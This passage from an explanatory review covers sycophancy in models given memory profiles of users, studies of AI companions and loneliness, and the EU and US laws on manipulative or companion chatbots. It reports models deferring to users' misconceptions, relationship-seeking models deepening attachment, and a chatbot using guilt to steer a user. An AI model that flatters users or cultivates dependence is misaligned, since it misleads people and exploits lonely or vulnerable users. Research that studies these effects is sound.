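When models were given a memory profile of the student, sycophancy rose by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini, compared with no background. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly, so the problem isn't inevitable. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable when given someone else's invented conversation, so part of the effect may come from having any long conversation in the context.

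Condensing a user's chats into notes seems to make models more likely to defer to the user's misconceptions. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems with simulated users who had expressed misconceptions in earlier chats. Models deferred more when they used the memory systems than when they read the full chat history, largely because of the step that extracts the memories. One possible reason is that a note such as "believes antibiotics cure colds" preserves the belief but drops the conversation in which the model corrected it.

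*PersistBench* (2026) defines this failure as letting stored beliefs or inferred attributes sway an answer that should be the same for everybody. This would include a model judging a thesis chapter more gently because of the user's trait score. None of these studies gave models a Big Five profile. But a personality profile is also a condensed note about the user, so developers should test for the same effect before using one.

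### Loneliness and reliance

Randomised trials have had mixed results on whether companionable chatbots help lonely people. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who used a chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely after each session. Their loneliness also fell gradually over the week, but so did the control group's, so the chatbot probably didn't cause that decline. On most days, though, people who had just used the chatbot were less lonely than the controls.

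How well AI companions appear to relieve loneliness depends on what they are compared with. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another experiment it describes, texting a randomly assigned human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI. However, the human pairs had briefly met face to face, which may account for some of the difference.

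*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) compared 306 people who gave up AI for two weeks with 319 who carried on as usual. Those who gave it up became less lonely by comparison (a coefficient of -0.099, p = .028) and interacted more with other people. The effect on loneliness only just reached significance, and participants knew which group they were in. The study also covered AI use in general, and few people use AI mainly for company. Even if someone feels better after every chat, they may still see less of their friends because of the time they spend chatting.

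A model's manner can affect how attached people become. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity, at several strengths, to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user. Relationship-seeking models increased every measure of attachment, even as people enjoyed the conversations less over time. Attachment peaked at a moderate strength, so an effusive model may be less habit-forming than a moderately warm one. The paper points out that attachment also deepens in healthy human relationships as the novelty fades, so deepening attachment isn't harmful in itself.

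Heavy use is a common warning sign of dependence. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review, describes a several-week trial in which some heavy or emotionally expressive users became lonelier and more reliant on the chatbot, while others got short-term relief. But people chose how much to use it, so those whose lives were getting worse may have used it more.

Loneliness may predict who benefits and who is at risk better than personality does. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which the link between using AI companions and wellbeing was strongest among very lonely people. It also cites evidence linking intensive use to lower wellbeing in people with little human support. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, older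 people who used AI for company were less lonely, especially if they had few human ties, but among these users, those who were more dependent on it were lonelier. The survey can't show whether the dependence or the loneliness came first.

None of these studies compared loneliness directly with Big Five scores. But loneliness can change, and a chatbot can ask about it. If a user is lonely, a developer would do better to check whether the user still sees other people than to adjust the chatbot's warmth to the user's neuroticism.

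### What the law requires

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The first ban covers systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques. The technique must also aim to materially distort a person's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

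The chatbot that made the student feel guilty about staying up would probably be legal, since getting a night's sleep does the student no significant harm. A companion chatbot that used the same guilt to get a user to spend their savings might break the law. The ban covers effects as well as aims, so a company couldn't escape it just by showing that it never intended the manipulation.

A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It applies only if the system also materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Personality and loneliness don't appear in the article. A severe anxiety disorder might count as a disability, but a high neuroticism score alone probably wouldn't, and it is unclear whether loneliness is a "social situation" in this sense. Under the Act's preamble, the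 bans should not affect lawful psychological treatment that follows medical standards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

American states have passed laws aimed at companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, covers systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering users, asking unprompted questions about their feelings and keeping up a personal dialogue. At the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours if it continues, operators must tell users that they aren't talking to a human. The opening notice is required no more than once a day. Operators must also have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. The state can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

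California's SB 243, as enacted in 2025, requires a similar notice only if a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human. Operators must publish their procedures for dealing with suicidal users. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed when an operator breaks the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

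A general assistant that remembers its users and comforts them could fall under either law, depending on how it behaves. Neither law limits how warm a chatbot may be or requires a company to disclose that it has tailored that warmth to a user's personality. An operator could fully comply with the notice rules while training its chatbot to use whichever tone brings each user back.
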